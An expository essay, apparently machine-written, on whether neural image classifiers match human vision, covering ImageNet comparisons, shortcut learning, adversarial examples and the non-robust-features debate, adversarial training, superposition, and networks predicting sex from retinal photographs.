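# Whether neural networks see as well as people but in an alien way

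## What it means to see as well as a person but differently

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each label in a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". The best classifiers match or beat people on the standard test of object recognition. The same classifiers can fail on images that people recognize easily, and researchers disagree about what to make of that. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) reports that critics dismiss the intelligence of such networks as "ersatz or alien". An ersatz visual system would be a poor copy of the human one that fails under difficult conditions, whereas an alien one might see perfectly well by means that people do not share. Supporters of a third view think that networks and brains have arrived at much the same solution.

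### How an image classifier works

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. These numbers pass through a stack of layers made of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

In a convolutional network, the leading type through the 2010s, each unit takes its input from a small patch, and the network applies the same weights across the whole image. Suppose the patch is three pixels by three, with weights of +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right. The weighted sum of the pixels is zero on an evenly lit patch and large where a bright region meets a dark one to its right, so the unit detects one kind of vertical edge. Rectification then replaces negative sums with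 zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so moving the edge by a pixel changes the result little.

The next layer takes these outputs as input and can combine edges into corners or stripes. Later layers can combine those into patterns that go with whole objects. A feature is any property of the image that the network computes and uses to choose a label, whether or not a person could name it. Vision transformers, which have displaced convolutional networks since about 2020, also build features layer by layer, but they relate patches all over the image to one another instead of sliding a filter across it.

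The last layer produces a score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so a network with only these three labels has to divide the full 100 per cent among cat, dog and truck, even when the photograph shows a teapot.

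Training sets the weights, which start out random. For each labelled image the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. In the example the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and finds, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The method's breakthrough came in 2012 with a network named AlexNet. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount that it trained on 1.2 million images and then sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories with a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, where the previous year's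 winner had managed 25.8. (Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is missing from the system's five best guesses.)

Any feature that raises the probability of the right label on the training images will lower the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the object. The training procedure doesn't require the network to use ears, wheels or outlines.

### How the brain recognises objects

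Cells in the retina turn light into electrical signals. They sample the scene finely at the fovea, the centre of gaze, and coarsely away from it. The signals travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Cells in V1 respond to simple features such as edges, orientation and contrast, according to *Biological direct-shortcut deep residual learning for sparse visual processing*.

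The ventral stream, the pathway that handles object identity, runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). At each stage, cells respond to a larger part of the visual field and to more complex features. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes IT cells as selective for what the object is and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. A weighted sum of their activity is enough to tell which object is present. The last layer of a classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum on its own features, and this resemblance explains much of neuroscientists' interest in these networks.

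IT activity carries information about the object in an image within 150 milliseconds of the image appearing, according to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*. People can name an object in a single glance, an ability that vision scientists call core object recognition. This speed leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth, which is the main reason scientists describe the ventral stream as feedforward, meaning that signals run one way from input to output, as they do in a standard classifier.

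The anatomy does not fit a one-way account of vision very well. Feedback connections in the ventral stream are about as dense as forward ones, and IT responses keep changing while the image stands still. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* therefore treats the one-way account as a first approximation, and probably an incomplete one. Feedback seems to matter most for ambiguous or complex scenes, so an experimenter has to limit it to compare people fairly with a feedforward network. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people each photograph for 200 milliseconds and followed it immediately with a noise pattern, which suppresses feedback as far as an experiment of this sort can. This means the network is compared with only part of human vision.

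### People and networks on ImageNet

The best-known comparison gave people all the time they wanted. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a yearly competition used 1,000 of its categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. Russakovsky (2014) compared that year's winning network, GoogLeNet, with two people. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at roughly a minute each, with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent, against GoogLeNet's 6.8. The second practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0 per cent on 258. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking a label that was on the list. The "human level" that networks were said to pass in early 2015 was the first person's score.

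Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison between people and networks more carefully. About a fifth of the images have more than one correct label, so they accepted any of them. Five of the researchers trained for the task and scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent, while the best network of 2020 scored 95.5. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored 99.1 per cent and the best network 95.0. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. Networks therefore matched people about five years after the first claims of superhuman accuracy, and they have kept improving. In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos put the best top-5 error below 1 per cent.

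In the 2014 comparison, the person and the network mostly got different images wrong. The first annotator missed 76 images and GoogLeNet missed 102, including 30 that both missed. If the errors had been unrelated, only about five would have overlapped by chance, but some images are hard or have the wrong label. The errors also differed in kind. About 37 per cent of the person's errors were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, compared with 7 per cent of the network's. Small or thin objects accounted for about a fifth of the network's errors and none of the person's.

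This does not prove an alien method, because the two people did not agree very closely either. Of 204 images that both labelled, one person missed 11 and the other missed 24. They missed 5 of the same images, and chance alone would give about one. Five images are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they show why a comparison between a person and a network also needs a comparison between two people.

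### Why equal accuracy leaves the method open

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the function a system computes from the algorithm it uses, and both from the physical machinery. Two pupils who multiply 25 by 16 compute the same function, but they use different algorithms if one adds up sixteen 25s and the other uses long multiplication. As long as both answer 400, nobody can tell which method each used, but their mistakes show it. The first pupil will say 375 or 425 after losing count, while the second will say 370 after forgetting to carry the 3.

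Researchers easily assume that a network that performs like a person also uses a human-like strategy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this tacit assumption and find the same mistake in animal psychology, where rats in one experiment seemed to see subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint.

The inference is weaker still for vision, because two systems with equal accuracy may not even compute the same function. Two observers who each label 90 of 100 images correctly may both miss the same ten, or each miss a different ten. A test set also contains only a small fraction of possible images. Differences in behaviour on images outside the test set are evidence of different algorithms, while agreement on them makes a shared algorithm more likely but does not prove it.

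The debate about machine vision runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- How accurate is the system on images like those it trained on?
- How well does its accuracy survive when the images change?
- How similar are its features and its errors to those of people?

ImageNet scores measure only accuracy. A network could remain very accurate when the images change and still make mistakes that no person would make, or it could fail on exactly the images where people fail.

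### Changing the images

X denotes an image and Y its correct label. The training distribution consists of P(X), the population of images from which the training examples came, and P(Y|X), the probability of each label for a given image. In a distribution shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, photographs taken at night have different pixel statistics from photographs taken at noon, but the correct label for a bus is still "bus". An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if inputs of its kind were absent from the training data or very rare in it.

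Some shifts arise naturally. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original recipe as closely as possible. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. The new pictures were not harder for people. All five of Shankar's labellers scored within one point of their score on the original test set. Under the same generous scoring, every network lost 5 to 8 points, and training on a billion additional photographs did not close the gap.

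Other shifts are synthetic. An experimenter adds noise, blurs the image or removes its colour, and can control the strength of the change, which makes for clean experiments. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones.

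Some images are optimised against a model, which means that a search program alters an image, or composes one from scratch, until a particular network gives the answer the experimenter wants. Such images might never occur on their own, so we can learn little from them about how often the network will fail in use, but we can learn a good deal about the features it relies on. The comparison with people is also unequal, because the usual search needs access to the network's internal gradients and nobody can run it on a human observer. Some optimised images show nothing recognisable, so they have no correct label, and we can ask only whether the network responds to them as people do.

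### Shortcuts

Accuracy can drop even when the correct label for each image stays the same, because a network may rely on something that only happened to accompany the label. Suppose a bakery wants a camera to tell rye loaves from wheat loaves, and collects 500 photographs of each. The rye loaves are on black trays and the wheat loaves on steel ones, with ten exceptions for each. A network that uses only the colour of the tray will label 980 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, and will do as well on new photographs from the same kitchen. If the bakery then replaces all its trays with steel ones, the network will label every loaf wheat and be right half the time.

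P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the whole image, has not changed, since a rye loaf is rye on any tray. But the probability of rye given a steel tray has risen from 2 per cent to 50. Many images share a single feature, and the probability of a label given that feature is an average over all of them, so it changes when the mix of images changes. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change is a shortcut.

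Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that learned to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it had relied on location, it did no better than chance when location no longer matched category. Nothing in its training data marked shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as "intended" depends on the observer. This matters for the whole dispute because calling a solution a shortcut assumes a view about which changes a system ought to withstand.

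### Three readings

On the first reading, networks see as well as people but in a different way. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, in Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), compared this to a flower that looks good to both a person and a bee, although they see quite different patterns in it and neither is under an illusion. If networks are like the bee, they should stay accurate on many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and their errors should be unlike those people make.

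If neural networks are a fragile imitation of human vision, their accuracy should collapse on images that people still find easy. Critics who call a classifier a "Potemkin village" suspect that it works only on the kinds of images it is expected to handle. Testing this requires comparing networks with people on the same images, since people also fail when an image is blurred enough.

Convergence predicts that a network will match people in both accuracy and errors, failing on the same images and giving the same wrong answers. The usual argument is that a hard enough task has few good solutions, so evolution and training arrive at the same one.

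A single network can fit some of these predictions and not others, since it may be robust to one kind of change and fail under another. Researchers also disagree about the standard of proof. Geirhos and colleagues, adapting an old maxim from animal psychology, argue that researchers should never credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. Buckner worries about the opposite bias, judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do, which he calls anthropofabulation. Results on ImageNet give some support to both concerns. Networks lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 where people did not, but the annotator with too little practice made slightly more than twice as many errors as GoogLeNet on the same 258 images.

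## Changes to an image too small for people to notice

A classifier can give different labels to two photographs that a person can hardly tell apart. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered this by searching for the slight changes to an image that would most increase a network's error. According to Communications of the ACM, the network classified one altered photograph, of a yellow school bus, as an ostrich. Such an image is called an adversarial example, meaning one that someone has altered by optimisation so that a network changes its label but people see no relevant change.

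Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could fool two networks trained on different subsets of the data. The two networks therefore share whatever weakness the perturbation exploits, so that weakness isn't just a random accident of one network's training.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then found a much quicker way to produce these images. In their best-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes GoogLeNet label it a gibbon. The comparison of classifiers to a Potemkin village comes from their paper. If they are right, high accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that a network has learned what a panda is.

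### How tiny changes add up

The quick method computes the whole perturbation η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss would change if any one number in the image rose slightly. Backpropagation computes it much as it does in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every number in the image moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

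A classifier that computes a single weighted sum of its inputs illustrates why this works. If every input changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs and the panda example's ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 1,054 times the mean absolute weight (150,528 × 0.007 ≈ 1,054). On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is roughly the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

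Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If its signs are random and the weights are all about equally large, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical change is 0.007 times the square root of 150,528, or 2.7 times the weight. The attack has nearly 400 times the effect because every shift changes the result in the same direction.

A deep network is more complex than a single weighted sum, but a rectified unit responds linearly on either side of zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and they took the success of such a crude method as evidence. With a larger ε, a network built from units with several linear pieces misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

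Linearity can't be the whole cause. Some adversarial examples exploit places where the network is far from linear, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The sum also shows only that many small shifts can together have a large effect, given the network's weights. It doesn't explain why a network trained on a million photographs gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

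### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on these patterns because the patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

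E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

The expression is the average, over the data, of the feature's value times the label, so it is large when the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has done its worst:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and the infimum (inf) means that each image is tested with the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Ilyas gave Communications of the ACM the example of a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A faint pattern in the fur may be as good a clue, but it is easy to overwrite.

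An example with made-up numbers shows how a good classifier can come to depend on a fragile feature. Suppose two independent measurements separate dogs from cats, both with bell-shaped distributions. Ear shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A ripple in the fur averages only +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, but its standard deviation is 0.025. A classifier that uses only the ears is right 84 per cent of the time, and one that uses only the ripple is right 98 per cent of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the ears get a weight of 1 and the ripple gets 80. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time. An average dog scores 1 × 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5. Lowering its ripple by 0.1 reduces the score by 8, to −3, and the classifier labels it a cat. If someone lowers every dog's ripple by 0.1 and raises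 every cat's by the same amount, accuracy falls to 9 per cent. The same shift in the ear measurement would only reduce the accuracy of the ears-only classifier from 84 to 82 per cent.

The best classifier for this data is therefore also very vulnerable, and the vulnerability doesn't come from an error in training. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clouds of data points. They show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter for telling the classes apart and the distance that limits the adversary. People choose how to measure the second distance, usually by how much the pixels change. Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict, though. The same work describes data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

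### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on real photographs with a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, they picked a target category, searched for a tiny change that would make the network classify the photograph as that category, and labelled the altered photograph accordingly. A photograph that clearly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They limited each change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps per number.

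They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the target categories at random, the network scored 63.3 per cent. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and a network trained on the original set scored 95.3 per cent.

In a harder version, each category always received the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as frogs. A network that learned from the visible objects in this set would call every ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 per cent. It had learned enough from the perturbations to name many objects correctly, even though the labels contradicted everything a person could see in its training pictures.

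The results on nine groups of ImageNet animals look even better, at 87.9 per cent for random targets and 64.4 per cent for fixed ones, but are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in those groups are dogs. If the test images follow the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58 per cent.

A second experiment tried to remove the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues took a network that had undergone adversarial training, which makes it resist small changes. For each training photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and altered it until the robust network's last layer of features responded as it did to the original. The new picture kept the original's label. Features that the robust network used therefore still went with the right label, while anything else in the picture came from an unrelated photograph and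 predicted nothing. As a control, they built a similar set from a standard network. They trained a new network on each set by the standard method and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Training | No change | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
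| Standard, set built from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, set built from the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training pictures made a network trained in the standard way far more robust, though still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Much of the vulnerability therefore depends on which features the data makes useful.

### What the wrong labels taught

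Both experiments used a trained network to make the new training set. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so that the second is partly copying it. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. He discarded every photograph it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unperturbed photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on those scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, with a dress labelled as an 8, for example. A new network trained on the clothing pictures with those labels then classified digits with 91 per cent accuracy.

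The original team replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, that this kind of copying supports their view. The second network could have a different architecture from the first, so it can't have copied the weights. It could have picked up only the features the first network used, and if those features had been useless on real photographs, the second network would have failed on real photographs. Wallace's mislabelled photographs probably work the same way. A mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse in a field a frog, and a new network can learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs.

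Wallace is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation, so learning from them does not by itself reveal invisible features. In his set, visible features such as green backgrounds could indicate the right category, but in the fixed-label experiment visible features consistently indicate the wrong one. The information about the right category therefore has to come from the perturbations.

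Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this difference matters. He trained a linear classifier on each of the two sets, using only features that small changes could not reverse. Trained on the set with random targets, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy, well above chance, so the perturbations in that set also carried some robust information. Trained on the fixed-label set, it reached 6.8 per cent, below chance. The 43.7 per cent from the fixed-label set is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 per cent from the random-target set.

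The formal definition has a weakness of its own, because it covers two quite different things. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity to change. He then built fragile but useful features in two ways:

- An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile clues. If 100 clues each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label and are otherwise independent, their sum has a correlation of about 0.71.
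- A contaminated feature mixes a robust, useful clue with a fragile, useless one. Floppy ears plus a meaningless flicker still predict "dog", but an adversary can reverse the total by changing the flicker.

Only an ensemble would mean that the network sees something people miss, because all the information in a contaminated feature comes from the ears. The fixed-label experiment again helps to tell the two apart. If a perturbation altered only the flicker, the images labelled "frog" would still show floppy ears, and the new network would do badly on ordinary dogs. Goh agreed that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds of feature, but said that nobody yet had a definition that did.

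Some adversarial examples carry no such information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target network 99.3 per cent of the time, but they made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for ordinary adversarial changes of the same size. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.8 per cent on ordinary photographs, because it had learned to give the visible objects the wrong names.

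Nakkiran also produced the weakness in a task with no fragile features. A network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel here, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They had claimed that repairing such defects would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful but fragile features would remain.

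Networks can learn the invisible features, but whether they favour them over the visible ones also depends on the perturbation. Nakkiran's version of the original experiment used larger changes. When he limited the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2 per cent of ordinary photographs and the shifted label, which it would give if it relied on visible features, to 27.3 per cent. When he instead limited the change to each pixel, it gave the correct label to 23.7 per cent and the shifted label to 40.4 per cent.

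The invisible features aren't necessarily foreign to human vision either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they rest on the same underlying patterns as robust features. A classifier trained only on non-robust features performed well above chance on a test set in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds were unrelated, it should have performed at chance. The comparison with a bee, which sees patterns on a flower that people can't, therefore fits these features only partly. Some of them may be faint traces of things that people see clearly, and others may be artefacts of the network's processing.

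### Whether people are immune

The contrast with human vision depends on a long-untested assumption that small changes to an image don't affect people. To test it, experimenters use neural networks to design a small change, then show people the changed image.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also affect people. They gave several networks a first stage that imitates how the eye's resolution falls off away from the centre of gaze, then designed changes that fooled all of them at once. Each pixel value could move by up to 32 of 255 levels. People saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The changes shifted their choices towards the label the experimenters intended. Flipping the changes upside down before adding them to the picture, which degrades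 it about as much, had a weaker effect, so poor image quality alone doesn't account for the errors. But a change of 32 levels is visible, and such brief viewing leaves little time for feedback in the brain.

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed participants two versions of one photograph, of a vase for instance, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the "cat" version more often than chance. The bias was slight, and nobody mistook the vase for a cat. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can reveal influences far too weak to change what anyone would call the object.

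Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, also in 2023, found much larger effects when they used a different kind of network to design the perturbations. Perturbations designed on standard networks hardly changed people's answers, but those of the same size designed on adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted what people reported seeing, and could steer them towards a category the experimenters had chosen. The perturbations were limited to a Euclidean distance of 30 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which would change each colour value by about 20 of 255 levels if spread evenly. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed a distance of 3 on ImageNet, a tenth as much. People can see changes as large as those Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used, which are small only compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs.

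People are therefore affected too, but far less than standard networks. Changes averaging about 2 levels took a standard CIFAR-10 network from 95 per cent accuracy to zero, while changes of up to 2 levels had a barely detectable effect on people's choices. Gaziv and colleagues' success suggests that robust networks and people use some of the same features. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) caution that partial overlap would be enough to explain that success, and find that robust networks do not share people's category boundaries.

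### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the usual goal of a low average loss with a harder one:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, θ the weights and δ a permitted change to the image x. The inner problem is to find the change that makes the loss highest, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent. The program changes the image slightly to raise the loss, brings it back within the limit if it has moved too far, and repeats. Ilyas and colleagues used seven such steps for each image. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, so every update needs several extra passes through the network.

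In the earlier example of dogs and cats, this procedure would push the classifier away from the ripple and towards the ears. Real networks lose some accuracy when they make the same shift. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the loss "is not necessarily a bad thing". He thinks the lower score is probably a more realistic estimate of how well a network does when it has to recognise images as people do.

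Networks trained this way have become much better on ImageNet, but a large gap remains. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Reznik and colleagues report the following results for four strong networks, the best two of which are on the leaderboard. Accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which the network's first choice was correct. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

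| Network | Weights (millions) | Ordinary images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Even the best network loses 17 points to a change that most people would struggle to notice. The true loss may be larger, because a better attack could only lower the figures in the last column. The larger networks do better, but part of the difference may come from training, since ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule than the other three.

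Robustness in this sense covers only small changes to pixels. A network can also become too robust, learning to ignore differences that people would consider important. A team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found that completely different images can lead a network to the same answer, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this.

### Why the weakness persists

Researchers have worked on adversarial examples for more than a decade without eliminating them, and they disagree about whether that is possible. Some mathematical arguments imply that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, nearly every image lies close to a boundary between categories, whatever the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues answer that this can't fully explain what happens in practice, since adversarial training does produce reasonably robust networks on standard photographs. Another theory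 is that networks are trained on too little data. In one simple model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. This fits the feature-based account well, because a network that has to discard fragile features can use less of the information in each photograph.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units could keep 20 features separate by giving each its own direction at right angles to the rest. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can hold many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where activating one feature with strength a also activates another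 by a times the overlap between their directions.

On ordinary images only a few features are active, and the network can learn to suppress the small false signals they cause in other features. An adversary can activate many features at once. Suppose 80 features each overlap with the "ostrich" feature by 0.05. Raising one by 0.25 adds only 0.0125 to the ostrich signal, but raising all 80 adds 1.0, which could be as much as a real ostrich would produce. The error can then grow from layer to layer.

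Gorton and Lewis tested this first in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature appeared, which controls the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition, and it roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks they examined closely.

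The evidence from a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, is less direct. Nobody can count its features, so Gorton and Lewis trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each layer's activity from a small number of features. The rebuilding was more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. Under a strong attack, the average in the last stage rose from 126 to 351.

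If this account is right, crosstalk among features unrelated to buses or ostriches could make the network call the school bus an ostrich, even if the picture contains not even a faint pattern that goes with ostriches. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain why networks learn from wrongly labelled adversarial images, since the interfering features are useful, but none of their experiments tests this. Their account does offer a reason why making networks more robust makes them less accurate. Superposition lets a network behave like a larger one, and without it the network can hold fewer features. It is still unknown how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, because Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

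## Signals in medical scans that doctors cannot see

A network can learn to recognise frogs from patterns that people don't notice, but people can recognise frogs without them. Medical scans are a stronger test of whether networks see something people miss, because networks can extract facts from some scans that specialists can't. Networks have also appeared to detect a disease in X-rays when they had largely learned which hospital took the picture. A network can look equally accurate on scans from the training hospitals whether it has found a real medical signal or learned to recognise the hospital.

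### A patient's sex in a retinal photograph

Eye doctors photograph the retina through the pupil to look for disease. The picture shows the blood vessels, the macula, where vision is sharpest, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors knew of nothing in it that distinguished men from women. *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age* calls predicting sex from these pictures "previously inconceivable", even to clinicians who had spent their careers examining retinas.

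In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. About a sixth came from UK Biobank, a British research project, and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on new patients from each source.

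AUC, or area under the curve, is here the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Several later papers wrongly quote the AUC of 0.97 as 97 per cent accuracy. If the scores of men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to about 91 per cent accuracy.

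The networks also estimated the age of UK Biobank patients from retinal images with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. They did much worse on HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, with an average error of 1.39 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for guessing the mean.

The test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so the study did not test the network at a new hospital. But UK Biobank used one model of camera for everyone, so the network could not have used the type of camera to tell men from women there. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for predicting sex with the same architecture, Inception-v3.

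To locate the information, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that assign a weight to each part of the image, and drew the weights as heat maps. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But the smaller networks were less powerful than the ones that scored 0.97 and may not have used the same clues. A heat map also shows only location, so it can't show whether the disc's size, its colour or the vessels that cross it matter.

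Later studies have not settled which features networks use to predict sex from retinal photographs. In patients with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study of people on the Japanese island of Kumejima, tried to predict sex from conventional measurements of the photographs instead of using heat maps. Another Kumejima study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features that networks use as elusive.

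If a few ordinary measurements of the retina were enough to tell a patient's sex, doctors would be able to see the signal but would not have learned to recognise it. They normally know a patient's sex already and have no reason to practise guessing it from a retina, whereas the networks learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

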